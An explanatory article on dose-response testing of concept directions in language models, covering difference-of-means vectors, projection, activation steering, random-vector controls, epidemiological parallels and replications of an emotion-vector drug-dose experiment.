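# Dose-response tests of concept directions in language models

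## Concept directions, projections and steering

A large language model turns text into vectors, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Researchers have found directions in the space of activations that seem to represent concepts such as fear, honesty or positive sentiment. In a dose-response test of such a direction, the experimenter varies either how strongly the input expresses the concept or how much of the direction they add to the activations, and records whether the result changes correspondingly. The term comes from pharmacology, where a dose-response curve plots a drug's effect against its dose.

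### The residual stream

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. The layers are connected by the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model keeps one vector at every token position, which starts as the token's learned embedding. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, so the residual stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one raw score for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

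The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. No single entry has a privileged meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers' weights to match would give a model that behaves identically. This is one reason to look for concepts in directions rather than in individual entries. Each layer changes the stream by adding a vector to it. An experimenter can change the stream in the same way, and the added vector stays there until a later layer removes it.

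The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode high-level concepts as directions. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes it as widely held, but it is still a hypothesis, and a direction computed for "honesty" may represent something else, or nothing meaningful.

### Building a direction from two averages

The usual recipe is the difference of means. The experimenter collects texts that express the concept and texts that do not, runs them all through the model, and records the residual stream at one chosen layer. The concept direction v is the mean activation of the positive group minus the mean activation of the negative group:

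v = μ₊ − μ₋

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built their pairs from multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consented to being changed so that it spoke in more slang. The two prompts in a pair differed only in the answer letter at the end, and they took the difference in activations at that letter. Averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces noise, because the quirks of individual questions tend to cancel, but it cannot remove a difference that runs through the whole dataset. For example, if the answer showing the behaviour were always "A", the vector would also encode the letter A.

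In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) computed directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write short stories in which a character feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, then averaged over all the stories for that emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. The resulting directions sometimes responded to features of the text unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, they ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model, found the main axes along which those activations varied, and removed the components along these axes from the emotion directions.

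The choice of negative group affects what the direction means. Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish contrastive negatives, which express the opposite of the concept, from random negatives, which only lack it. A "safe code" direction built against malicious requests separates safe from malicious, while one built against arbitrary text would also capture how code differs from other text. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's fear vector represents fear relative to emotions in general.

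Other methods can also find concept directions, and for some concepts they give nearly the same result. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used five methods to derive a sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT2-small. It compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 100% for two vectors pointing the same way and zero for two at right angles. The difference-of-means direction had a similarity of 99.1% with the direction from a logistic-regression classifier and 94.6% with the one from principal component analysis, a method that finds the axis of greatest variation. Its similarity with a random direction was 0.5%.

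### Reading and steering, with numbers

To read an activation h, one projects it onto the concept direction:

projection = h·v / ‖v‖

Here h·v is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up) and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The result is the length of the part of h that lies along v, with a minus sign if it points the other way. To steer, one adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs, and lets the remaining layers compute from the altered vector:

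h ← h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering coefficient. A negative α pushes away from the concept.

Suppose the residual stream had only two entries. Two fearful texts give the activations (5, 6) and (7, 2), and two neutral texts give (2, 2) and (4, −2). The group means are (6, 4) and (3, 0), so their difference is v = (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. If a new text has the activation h = (2, 1), its projection onto v is (2×3 + 1×4) / 5 = 2.

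The fearful texts project to 7.8 and 5.8, an average of 6.8, and the neutral texts project to 2.8 and 0.8, an average of 1.8. The new text's projection of 2 is close to the neutral average, so it counts as neutral even though its projection is above zero. Zero on this scale does not mark the absence of fear, so a projection is informative only when compared with others.

Steering the same activation gives:

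| α | Steered activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 3) | 4.5 |
| 1 | (5, 5) | 7 |
| 2 | (8, 9) | 12 |

Each unit of α adds 5, the length of v, to the projection. This is also the gap between the two group averages (6.8 − 1.8), so α = 1 raises the projection of a typical neutral activation to about that of a typical fearful one. At α = 2 the projection is 12, well above that of any of the four texts used to compute the direction. Real experiments often push activations this far or further. Tigges and colleagues say they are wary of this, because a model may not behave sensibly on activations unlike those it normally produces. Some researchers first rescale v to length 1, which changes the effect of a given α, so coefficients from different papers are not directly comparable.

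### The reading curve and the steering curve

The two operations give two kinds of graph. A reading curve plots the projection of the model's activations (the response) against the intensity of the concept in the input text (the dose). For example, one could run film reviews ranging from scathing to ecstatic through the unaltered model and check whether the projection onto a sentiment direction rises as the reviews become more positive.

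A steering curve plots some measure of the model's output against α, with the prompt held fixed. The added vector is the dose and the output is the response. In a minimal example, Panickssery and colleagues set α to −1, 0 and 1 in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. They measured the average probability the model assigned to the answer that matched the target behaviour, over 50 held-out questions. For corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction or modification), the probabilities were 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83. For sycophancy they were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector slightly lowered the probability.

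The run at α = 0 is the control. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the model always picks its most probable next token, so any difference from the control is due to α and not to chance. The study built the direction from half of its 100 items and tested it on the other half. This split matters because experimenters commonly try many layers and keep the one where steering works best, and an effect measured on the same texts that guided the choice will look larger than it is.

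One quantity can never serve as the response in a steering test, and that is the projection of the steered activation itself. The table shows why. Adding αv raises the projection by α‖v‖ whatever v happens to be:

(h + αv)·v / ‖v‖ = h·v / ‖v‖ + α‖v‖

The line is straight regardless of what the model computes. Adding a random vector and projecting onto that same vector would give the same line. Evidence has to come from something the model computes after the addition, either its output or its activations at later layers.

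Projections at later layers can also be misleading. The residual stream carries forward whatever anyone adds to it, so part of αv may still be present ten layers later, and a projection onto v at that depth may simply measure the injection again. A response that the experimenter did not inject is more convincing. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested for one in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. Then they altered the internal representation of one written state, left the visible text alone, and looked at the next state. If the model was using the edited value, it should apply the next move to that value and produce a new, predictable answer. It did so on 80% of items in one version of the task and 91% in another, against about 2% for comparable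 edits in random directions.

The same authors then tested ordinary steering on two tasks where it worked well, changing verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model and translating English to Spanish in a Llama model. They made the steering vectors by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads, a method related to the difference of means. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median change in the model's activation when a proper prompt sets up the task. Scaled down to that length, they had very little effect. The authors tested only these two settings and picked them for strong steering, but the result limits what a steering curve can show. A strong response in the output is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but it does not show that the steered activation resembles the one the model reaches by itself.

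### Where the tests came from

Arithmetic on concept vectors is older than large language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the idea to word2vec, a 2013 method for representing words as vectors. In word2vec, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, applied steering vectors to the residual stream and called the method activation addition. They ran two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through a model and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. They then multiplied the difference by an "injection coefficient" and added it while the model processed a new prompt. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, and the steered model continued it with a declaration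 of love. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. They also noted that an added vector can have any strength, whereas a word is either in a prompt or absent from it. This advantage over prompting makes steering curves possible.

The habit of testing a direction in several ways comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*. They proposed four kinds of experiment, borrowing from neuroscience and genetics. Correlation asks whether the projection predicts the concept on new data. Manipulation adds or subtracts the direction and looks for a change in behaviour. Termination removes the direction and looks for a loss of performance, much as a lesion study does in the brain, and recovery puts it back after a complete removal to see whether the performance returns. Removal is a small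 variation on the steering equation, in which one subtracts exactly as much of v as the activation contains:

h ← h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

For the activation (2, 1) in the example this gives (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto v is zero.

Zou and colleagues ran the first three of these tests on a direction for utility, meaning how pleasant or desirable a situation is, in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The direction from logistic regression predicted the concept best but barely changed the model's behaviour when they added or subtracted it. The difference of means did best across the three tests together. In GPT2-small, by contrast, the same two methods gave almost the same vector for sentiment, which suggests that how much the method matters varies with the model and the concept. The utility result also showed early on that a direction can be good for reading a concept or for steering the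 model without being good for both.

The methods from both papers are still in regular use. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists activation addition and representation engineering among the most common algorithms and builds its own vectors by difference of means. Researchers now vary the dose more finely than they did in the earlier work. In the utility experiment, Zou and colleagues cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. They scored the continuations with a sentiment classifier and counted how often the one with the direction added scored higher. This compares only two doses, so it doesn't show what happens between or beyond them.

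## Why a graded response counts as evidence

Comparing only two doses can make a steering vector look successful when it isn't. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, built a vector for hallucination (presenting invented information as fact) in each of four models and had another language model score the steered answers from 0 to 4. Adding the vector raised the average score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Subtracting it should have lowered the score, but also raised it to about 2.08. For sycophancy, the averages followed the expected order: 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. An experimenter who tried only α = 0 and a positive α would have concluded that both vectors worked.

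The general argument for graded tests runs as follows:

1. The concept comes in degrees. A text can be slightly angry or very angry.
2. If a direction represents the concept, the projection should rise as texts get angrier, and adding more of the direction should make the output angrier.
3. Rival explanations, such as luck or some other feature of the texts, rarely predict the same order.
4. An ordered response is therefore evidence that the direction represents the concept.

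Reading and steering can come apart, since some directions detect a concept well but suppress it when added, so each needs its own test. How much an ordered response proves depends on how likely the same order would be under a rival explanation. In Bayesian terms, one takes the odds that seemed right before the test and multiplies them by

P(order | the direction represents the concept) / P(order | the rival explanation)

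If the rival predicts the order equally well, the ratio is 1 and the result does nothing to separate the two.

### How often luck gives the right order

If a direction is meaningless, its projections put n texts in a random order, and only one of the n! possible orders matches the intensity of the concept. Two texts fall in the right order by chance half the time, three texts once in 6, four once in 24 and five once in 120. Even a true anger direction can get the order wrong, because texts are noisy. If it puts five texts in perfect order 60% of the time, that result is 0.6 ÷ (1/120) = 72 times as likely with the true direction as by chance. With two texts the ratio can't exceed 2, because a meaningless direction orders them correctly half the time.

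These figures hold only if the experimenter chose the direction and layer in advance. Someone who tries 30 layers and keeps the best has about a 22% chance of finding at least one perfect order of five by luck, if the layers are independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true chance is probably lower.

An on/off contrast can also rule out luck if each group contains hundreds of texts. Extra levels are mainly useful for testing explanations that predict a different response shape, such as a jump at the first sign of anger followed by a flat line.

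The 1-in-120 figure does not carry over to steering curves. When α is small, almost any smooth measure f of the output changes in a straight line:

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α(v·∇f)

Here ∇f is the direction in which f rises fastest. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) uses an approximation of this kind. If v is random, the line slopes upwards about half the time, and the response then rises with every dose, whether there are five doses or fifty. Adding doses therefore does little to rule out luck, so the experimenter has to compare the slope for v with the slopes for other vectors.

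### The biological gradient

Epidemiologists have used the same reasoning since at least the 1960s. They often cannot run experiments, so they judge from observation whether smoking, say, causes lung cancer or merely accompanies it. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, in *The Environment and Disease* (1965), listed nine aspects of an association to consider before calling it causal. One was the "biological gradient", or dose-response curve. Among doctors, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those smoking 1–14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15–24 and 2.27 for 25 or more. Hill thought this gradient added "a very great deal" to the simpler finding that smokers had a higher death rate. Any other explanation would need a factor that varied with how much people smoked as well as whether they smoked, and such a factor should be easy to detect.

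Hill thought the case against smoking would have been weaker, but not necessarily destroyed, if light smokers had died more often than heavy smokers. Later epidemiologists have put less weight on gradients. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, concluded that a monotonic association is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, thought a gradient may be worth less than people generally believe, because a third factor that influences both the exposure and the disease can easily produce one. They note that a gradient still raises the rating of an observational finding under GRADE, the most widely adopted system for rating medical evidence.

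A graded response is most useful as evidence when two theories predict different dose-response curves. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute about women on oestrogen therapy, who had higher rates of cancer of the womb lining. One theory was that oestrogen caused the cancer, in which case risk should rise with longer use. The other was that oestrogen caused bleeding that sent women to a doctor, who then found existing cancers earlier. In that case, risk should be highest in women who had used oestrogen only briefly, because the bleeding tends to start early. Among recent users, the association was the same for short-term and long-term use. This ruled out detection as the explanation for all but a small fraction of the cases, although it did not show the rise that the causal theory predicted.

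### Ordered, linear and proportional responses

Hill's death rates are ordered, because each heavier-smoking group has a higher rate. They are also close to linear, meaning that equal increases in dose bring equal increases in response. If we assume each group smokes the middle number of cigarettes in its band, each extra cigarette a day adds about 0.07 deaths per 1,000, both from non-smokers to light smokers and from light to moderate smokers. The rates are not proportional to dose, because proportional rates would double when the dose doubled and be zero at a dose of zero, and some non-smokers die of lung cancer too.

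To count as evidence for a concept direction, the readings only have to rise in the same order as the concept's intensity. "Annoyed", "angry" and "furious" have a natural ranking, but nobody can say whether the step from "annoyed" to "angry" is as large as the step from "angry" to "furious". An experimenter could score them 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 10, and the choice would affect whether the curve of readings is straight but not whether the readings are in order. Expecting projections to be proportional to intensity makes even less sense, because a projection of zero does not mean the concept is absent.

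In steering, α is a true numerical scale, so it makes sense to ask whether the response curve is straight. Straightness is weak evidence, though, because nearly any vector gives a straight line at small α. At large α, the curve has to bend if the response has an upper limit, such as a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

Order also requires a response that can take more than two values. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) objected that researchers relied mainly on subjective demonstrations of steering, and made an early call for finer measurement. They asked for tests in open-ended contexts, scores that use the model's probabilities, and comparisons both across behaviours and with the unsteered model.

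In one example, Pres and colleagues prompted Llama 2 Chat to be farsighted, steered it towards short-term thinking, and had it choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. Steering raised the probability of "immediate" to 0.39, equal to that of "latter", whereas none of the unsteered model's ten most likely words corresponded to taking the car now. The generated answer was still to wait, so the steering would seem to have failed if judged by the text alone. Pres and colleagues measured a graded response but used only one steering coefficient in each test. They credit Tan and colleagues (2024) with varying the coefficient from −1.5 to 1.5 and with proposing that strong steering should make the logit difference rise throughout that range.

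### Gradients with another cause

A graded response can come from something other than the concept. For example, the risk of Down syndrome rises with birth order, but only because mothers tend to be older at each successive birth and the risk rises with the mother's age.

An "anger" direction might track exclamation marks instead, perhaps because the angry texts used to find it contained more of them. If an experimenter tests such a direction on five complaints about a late parcel, ranging from mild irritation to rage, with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7 exclamation marks, the projections will come out in perfect order. Chance would produce this order only once in 120 times, but a direction that tracks exclamation marks would produce it every time, so the result does not show whether the direction tracks anger or punctuation.

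The remedy is to use texts that vary only the concept, or to vary the concept and the suspected feature separately:

| Text | Projection if the direction follows anger | Projection if it follows exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Mild irritation, no exclamation marks | Low | Low |
| Rage, no exclamation marks | High | Low |
| Mild irritation, many exclamation marks | Low | High |
| Rage, many exclamation marks | High | High |

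Anthropic used prompts that differed only in the drug dose a user reported taking.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found a case of this problem in steering. They built vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given setting. Steering with these vectors raised the log-probability of the target answer, relative to the alternative, by 4.63 more than steering with random vectors did. They then changed the labels so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, and applied the same vectors. The effect on the original letters was still 3.00, but the effect on the original meanings was −0.33. Testing more doses under the original labels would not have shown that the vectors followed the letters more than the meanings, because "expected" and "C" were the same answer. On another dataset,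 where the answers rated actions as bad, OK or good, the vectors followed meaning more than letters.

Some rival concepts are part of the text's meaning, so cleaning up the punctuation does not remove them. For example, a supposed anger direction might track emotional intensity in general. Testing this requires a contrast, such as a second set of texts that grow more joyful. The response should rise on these texts if the direction tracks intensity, and stay flat or fall if it tracks anger. In a steering test, one would score the output for joy as well as anger. Höfler (2005) gives a medical parallel in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*. Bicycle helmets should prevent head injuries but not injuries to other parts of the body. If helmet wearers had fewer of both, the likely explanation would be that careful riders tend to wear helmets.

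Steering results could also arise because any large vector would have had the same effect. Large additions tend to garble the output, and a grader looking for anger may mistake broken sentences and repeated capitals for rage. The garbling gets worse as α increases, so anger scores could rise with each dose even if the vector doesn't represent anger. The usual control is to add random vectors with the same norm as the steering vector at every dose.

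*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows why a random-vector control matters. The researchers steered a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model while it wrote stories, using a direction for events that change relationships between characters, and measured the share of such events in each story. At the highest strength, adding the direction raised the average share by 26.07 percentage points and subtracting it lowered the share by 32.70. But a random vector of the same length also lowered the share at that strength, so comparing only with the unsteered model overstates how well the direction suppresses such events and understates how well it promotes them. Compared with the random vector, adding the direction still raised the share and subtracting it still lowered it. The study used only one random vector, and another might have shifted the share by a different amount.

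Raj used many more controls, at 109 combinations of model, behaviour and steering strength. Some were random vectors of the same length as the real vector. Others were built from the same examples as the real vector, but with the positive and negative examples swapped in randomly chosen pairs. A third group were random vectors scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vectors moved the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average in the intended direction, while all three groups of controls had effects near zero. This makes it unlikely that the vector's length, the way Raj built it or general disruption to the model explains the effect. As Raj points out, the result does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

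Scaling the controls is necessary because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues also equalised the disturbance when they tested a direction against sycophancy in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. None of 320 random vectors matched the real vector's average effect, but four of 320 vectors with randomly swapped pairs exceeded it. Those four were enough for the real vector to fail the threshold set in advance, though they were close to copies of it, with cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93.

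In a space with thousands of dimensions, purely random vectors are nearly at right angles to the concept direction and to most other meaningful directions. If the concept direction outperforms them, that is good evidence that the choice of direction matters. It does not show which concept the direction carries, so this test cannot replace a comparison with a rival concept.

### Effects without a gradient

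A direction can represent a concept without producing a graded response. If the concept is all-or-nothing, such as whether a whole number is prime, a good direction should produce a jump in the response. Pres and colleagues give factuality as an example, because statements tend to be either factual or not, which makes it hard to write texts that become steadily more factual.

Some effects appear only above a threshold. The synthetic oestrogen DES raises the risk of a vaginal cancer in a single jump, and Rothman and Greenland suggest that every dose doctors gave may have been large enough to produce the maximum effect. Jung and colleagues tried six steering strengths, each double the previous one. Steering worked in both directions only at the two highest strengths, so they would have missed the effect if they had stopped at the fourth.

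Real effects can even reverse as the dose rises. Zoeller and Vandenberg (2015), in *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)*, say regulatory toxicology assumes, as a basic principle, that an effect's severity is proportional to exposure. Yet hundreds of studies have reported non-monotonic curves for endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. *Health Risk Assessment of Dietary Chemical Exposures* (2025) cites studies in which bisphenol A changed the behaviour of mice at low doses but not at higher ones. Toxicologists still disagree about how strong the evidence is, and *Implications of Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals for Human Health* (2026) recommends considering the specific chemical, tissue and outcome in each case.

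*Human infertility* (2013) explains that two overlapping monotonic effects can produce a non-monotonic curve. The same could happen in steering. If a vector promotes anger at every dose but also garbles the output more as the dose increases, the measured anger may rise and then fall, even though the direction represents anger.

A non-monotonic curve counts against a direction only if there was good reason to expect a monotonic one over the doses tested. Rothman and Greenland make the same point about disease, arguing that a non-monotonic curve refutes only causal hypotheses specific enough to predict a monotonic one. Experimenters can make their hypothesis this specific by writing down the expected shape and dose range before they run the test. Otherwise they can too easily explain away a reversal as a threshold or a side effect.

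## Whether projection tracks how strongly an input expresses a concept

To draw a reading curve, an experimenter needs texts that are ranked by intensity before the model processes them. One way to get them is to change only a number in a sentence.

### Drug doses

Anthropic's researchers tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", varying X from a safe dose to a dangerous one. They measured projections onto the emotion vectors described earlier at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, so the reply could not affect the measurement. As the dose rose, the projection onto the "afraid" vector increased and the projection onto the "calm" vector decreased.

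Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the test on an open model and described the original in more detail. Anthropic used six templates and plotted four emotions (afraid, happy, sad and calm) for each. Another template varied how many hours someone had gone without food, and "afraid" rose there too. The readings were cosine similarities, which equal the projection divided by the length of the activation, and they stayed between about −0.08 and 0.08. Such small values are normal in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the test depends on how they change.

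Changing only a number avoids a problem in most reading tests, where texts that express a concept tend to use different words from texts that don't. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured how large this problem can be. They had language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as compassion and cruelty, then tried to distinguish the two sides using only word counts. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen story from one side scores higher than a randomly chosen story from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The median for word counts was 0.986. A concept direction that separates such stories almost perfectly may therefore be detecting only differences in word use.

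A poorly estimated direction can also separate two groups. Scherbakov and colleagues' directions built from only eight stories per side reached median AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93 on new stories, but two directions built from different sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the similarity rose to 0.91 to 0.93.

Projection also depends on which token is measured. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, looked for the tokens on which each of 171 emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B peaked. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that carry no concept. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. A dose test avoids much of this problem by measuring the same token in the same position every time.

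### Danger or the size of the number

The fixed sentence leaves one obvious rival explanation. A direction that responded to large numbers in general would also give a rising curve.

Large numbers might just happen to push activations towards "afraid", and the fall in "calm" does little to rule this out. Anthropic's vectors measure each emotion against the average of all of them, so opposed emotions tend to have opposed vectors. Anything that pushes activations towards "afraid" would probably push them away from "calm" too.

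The shape of the curve could help show whether the projection tracks danger or the size of the number. The usual adult maximum for Tylenol is about 4,000 mg a day, so 2,000 mg is hardly more alarming than 1,000 mg, while 8,000 mg is much more alarming than 4,000 mg. If the projection tracks danger, it should stay fairly flat at first and then climb, with a bend near 4,000 mg that we wouldn't expect if it tracked only the size of the number.

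Scherbakov and colleagues added a control instead. They used a second Tylenol prompt from the Anthropic study, in which a user feels great, is no longer in pain and asks for help getting more of the drug. They varied the dose from 1,000 to 9,000 mg. In the control prompt, the user has walked 1,000 to 9,000 steps and asks for help walking more. The two prompts contain the same numbers in nearly the same sentence, but walking 9,000 steps is harmless. They also tested cough syrup, from 100 to 900 ml, and ibuprofen, from 100 to 19,200 mg.

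They ran all four prompts through Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and measured projections at the last token of the prompt. In each model, projections onto the directions they plotted rose with the amount of every drug and stayed near zero for steps. Projections onto a random direction also stayed near zero.

The way they chose the directions weakens this result. They scored each of the 1,036 directions by its change from the lowest to the highest amount, averaged over the three drugs, minus the change for steps. They then plotted the two directions with the highest scores. Directions selected this way will tend to rise for drugs and stay flat for steps, because the score rewards exactly that pattern. The single random direction was not selected this way. A fairer control would generate 1,036 random directions, select the best two by the same rule and measure how far they rise.

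The result shows that the three models' activations distinguish a growing drug dose from a growing step count, and that projections onto some concept directions do too. It is weaker evidence that a direction chosen in advance for fear would distinguish them. Anthropic's test is stronger evidence on that point, since "afraid" is the obvious emotion to check for an overdose.

Even a perfect result with the step control would not show whether the direction tracks danger or just the quantity of medicine. Changing the unit would separate the two, because 8,000 micrograms has the same number as 8,000 mg but is only 8 mg, far too little to do harm. Another check would be a template in which larger numbers are safer, such as the distance to an approaching wildfire. A fear reading should then fall as the number grows.

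### What the replications found

Hong rebuilt the whole procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 205,200 new stories covering 171 emotions. The test used six templates and four emotions, giving 24 curves. For each curve, Hong computed the Spearman correlation between the number in the prompt and the reading. This statistic compares only the rank order of two quantities. It is 1 if they always rise together, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and near 0 if they show no consistent trend.

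The correlation had the expected sign in 19 of the 24 curves, and its absolute value exceeded 0.7 in 20. If each sign were an independent coin toss, at least 19 would be correct about 0.3% of the time. The true probability is higher because the four emotions are related, so their curves are not independent.

Five curves had the wrong sign, but only four had a weak correlation, so at least one curve must have moved strongly and consistently in the wrong direction.

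The count of strong correlations overstates the evidence that projection tracks how strongly an input expresses a concept. When prompts differ only in a number, the activations may shift gradually as the number grows, and a gradual shift makes projections rise or fall steadily along many directions, including meaningless ones. Spearman correlation also ignores the size of the change, so a tiny but steady drift scores as high as a large rise. The sign of the correlation is better evidence, because a meaningless direction would match the expected sign only by chance.

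The vertical axis in Hong's plots is labelled "cosine similarity" but runs from −1.5 to 2.0, and a cosine cannot go above 1 or below −1. Hong attributes the wider range to differences between the models, but the plotted values must be on some other scale, perhaps unnormalised projections. Their sizes therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's, though the directions of the trends can.

Two other replications did not include the dose test. Hollowell studied only how the emotion vectors are arranged relative to one another and left out every test that involves an assistant, because the base version of Gemma 2 27B has no assistant turn. *Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma 4 31B, lists story generation, vector extraction, analysis, validation on outside text and steering among its completed steps, but no test with numerical templates.

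| Replication | Model | Dose test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong | Llama 3.1 8B | Six templates, four emotions | 19 of 24 curves had the expected sign |
| Scherbakov and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Three drugs and a step count | Selected directions rose for drugs only |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B (base) | None | – |
| *Gemotions* | Gemma 4 31B | None | – |

The validation step in *Gemotions* shows why testing on outside text is no substitute for a dose-response test. *Gemotions* projected 5,000 samples from the Pile, a large document collection, and 5,000 samples of chatbot conversations onto its emotion vectors. "Reflective" had the highest average in both, at 0.060 and 0.062, and "lonely" came second in both, at 0.055. The project takes this agreement as evidence that the vectors work outside the stories. But it would be surprising if documents and chatbot conversations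 expressed loneliness equally. A simpler explanation is that ordinary text differs from the stories in some constant way that shifts every reading by a similar amount.

### Texts that people have rated

Most concepts have no convenient number to vary, so researchers often use human ratings as the dose. Star ratings are the simplest case. Scherbakov and colleagues collected 100 Amazon reviews for each of four ratings (one, two, four and five stars) in each of ten product categories. They kept only reviews of similar length, so that length could not explain the result. They defined the sentiment direction as the difference of means between five-star and one-star reviews.

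The five-star average lies above the one-star average by construction, so the test is whether the other two groups fall between them in the right order. They did at all 37 layers the study examined in Qwen3-8B. Four groups can come in 12 orders that keep five stars above one star, so the right order would occur by chance at a single layer about one time in 12. Agreement across the 37 layers adds little further evidence, because each layer builds on the one before.

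Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so the count of 37 presumably includes the token embeddings, which the model looks up before any layer runs. If so, the reviews are already in order before the model has combined any words, and vocabulary alone can produce the ordering. The ordering would then reflect sentiment correctly but be poor evidence that the model has computed what each review means.

Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025) ran a finer test in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, using 6,300 sentences from Danish hymns, Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, Hemingway's prose and Sylvia Plath's poetry. At least two people had rated each sentence from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive). The test used a sentence-embedding model, a small network that turns a whole sentence into one vector and doesn't generate text. The result is therefore evidence about reading concepts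 by projection in general, and only indirect evidence about the residual stream of a chatbot.

The sentiment direction was built only from sentences with extreme ratings, 204 rated 7 or higher and 168 rated 3 or lower. The remaining sentences' projections onto it had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings. The best ready-made sentiment classifier tested reached 0.60, and two dictionary methods, which add up scores for individual words, reached 0.49 and 0.50.

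The correlation of 0.66 probably does not come only from separating very positive sentences from very negative ones. The direction was built from 372 sentences, 40% of all the extreme ones, which leaves about 558 extreme sentences in a test set of roughly 5,900. More than 90% of the test sentences therefore had middling ratings, and a direction that failed to order them would be very unlikely to reach 0.66. A direction built by contrasting the two extremes can thus give graded readings for the sentences in between.

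The classifiers were worse than the projections at tracking how strongly a text expresses sentiment, although their correlations with human ratings were not much lower. They sort text into positive, neutral and negative, and Lyngbaek and colleagues converted the classifiers' confidence into a score. These scores clustered at zero and at the two ends, whereas the projections spread out smoothly, as human ratings do when averaged across many people.

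The human raters' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with one another, slightly below the 0.66 between projection and the raters' average score. An average is less noisy than any one person's rating and therefore easier to correlate with, so the higher figure does not show that projection measures sentiment better than people do. The raters' limited agreement with one another does suggest that much of the remaining disagreement comes from the ratings and not from the direction.

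The same direction also worked on text unlike its source. On 8,870 sentences from EmoBank, a collection that includes letters, blogs, newspapers and travel guides, projection had a correlation of 0.67. Within individual types of text, the correlation ranged from 0.52 for travel guides to 0.66 for newspapers. The best classifier had an overall correlation of 0.65 but did better than projection on letters, blogs and essays.

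Hollowell's study also includes a graded test that uses emotions instead of texts. Psychologists have published ratings of pleasantness and intensity for 45 of the study's 171 emotions. Hollowell compared each emotion's pleasantness rating with its position on the main axis along which the emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B differ. The correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Intensity ratings correlated with position on the second axis at 0.67, compared with 0.66 in Claude. The intensity result held only with the full set of emotions and in later layers, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

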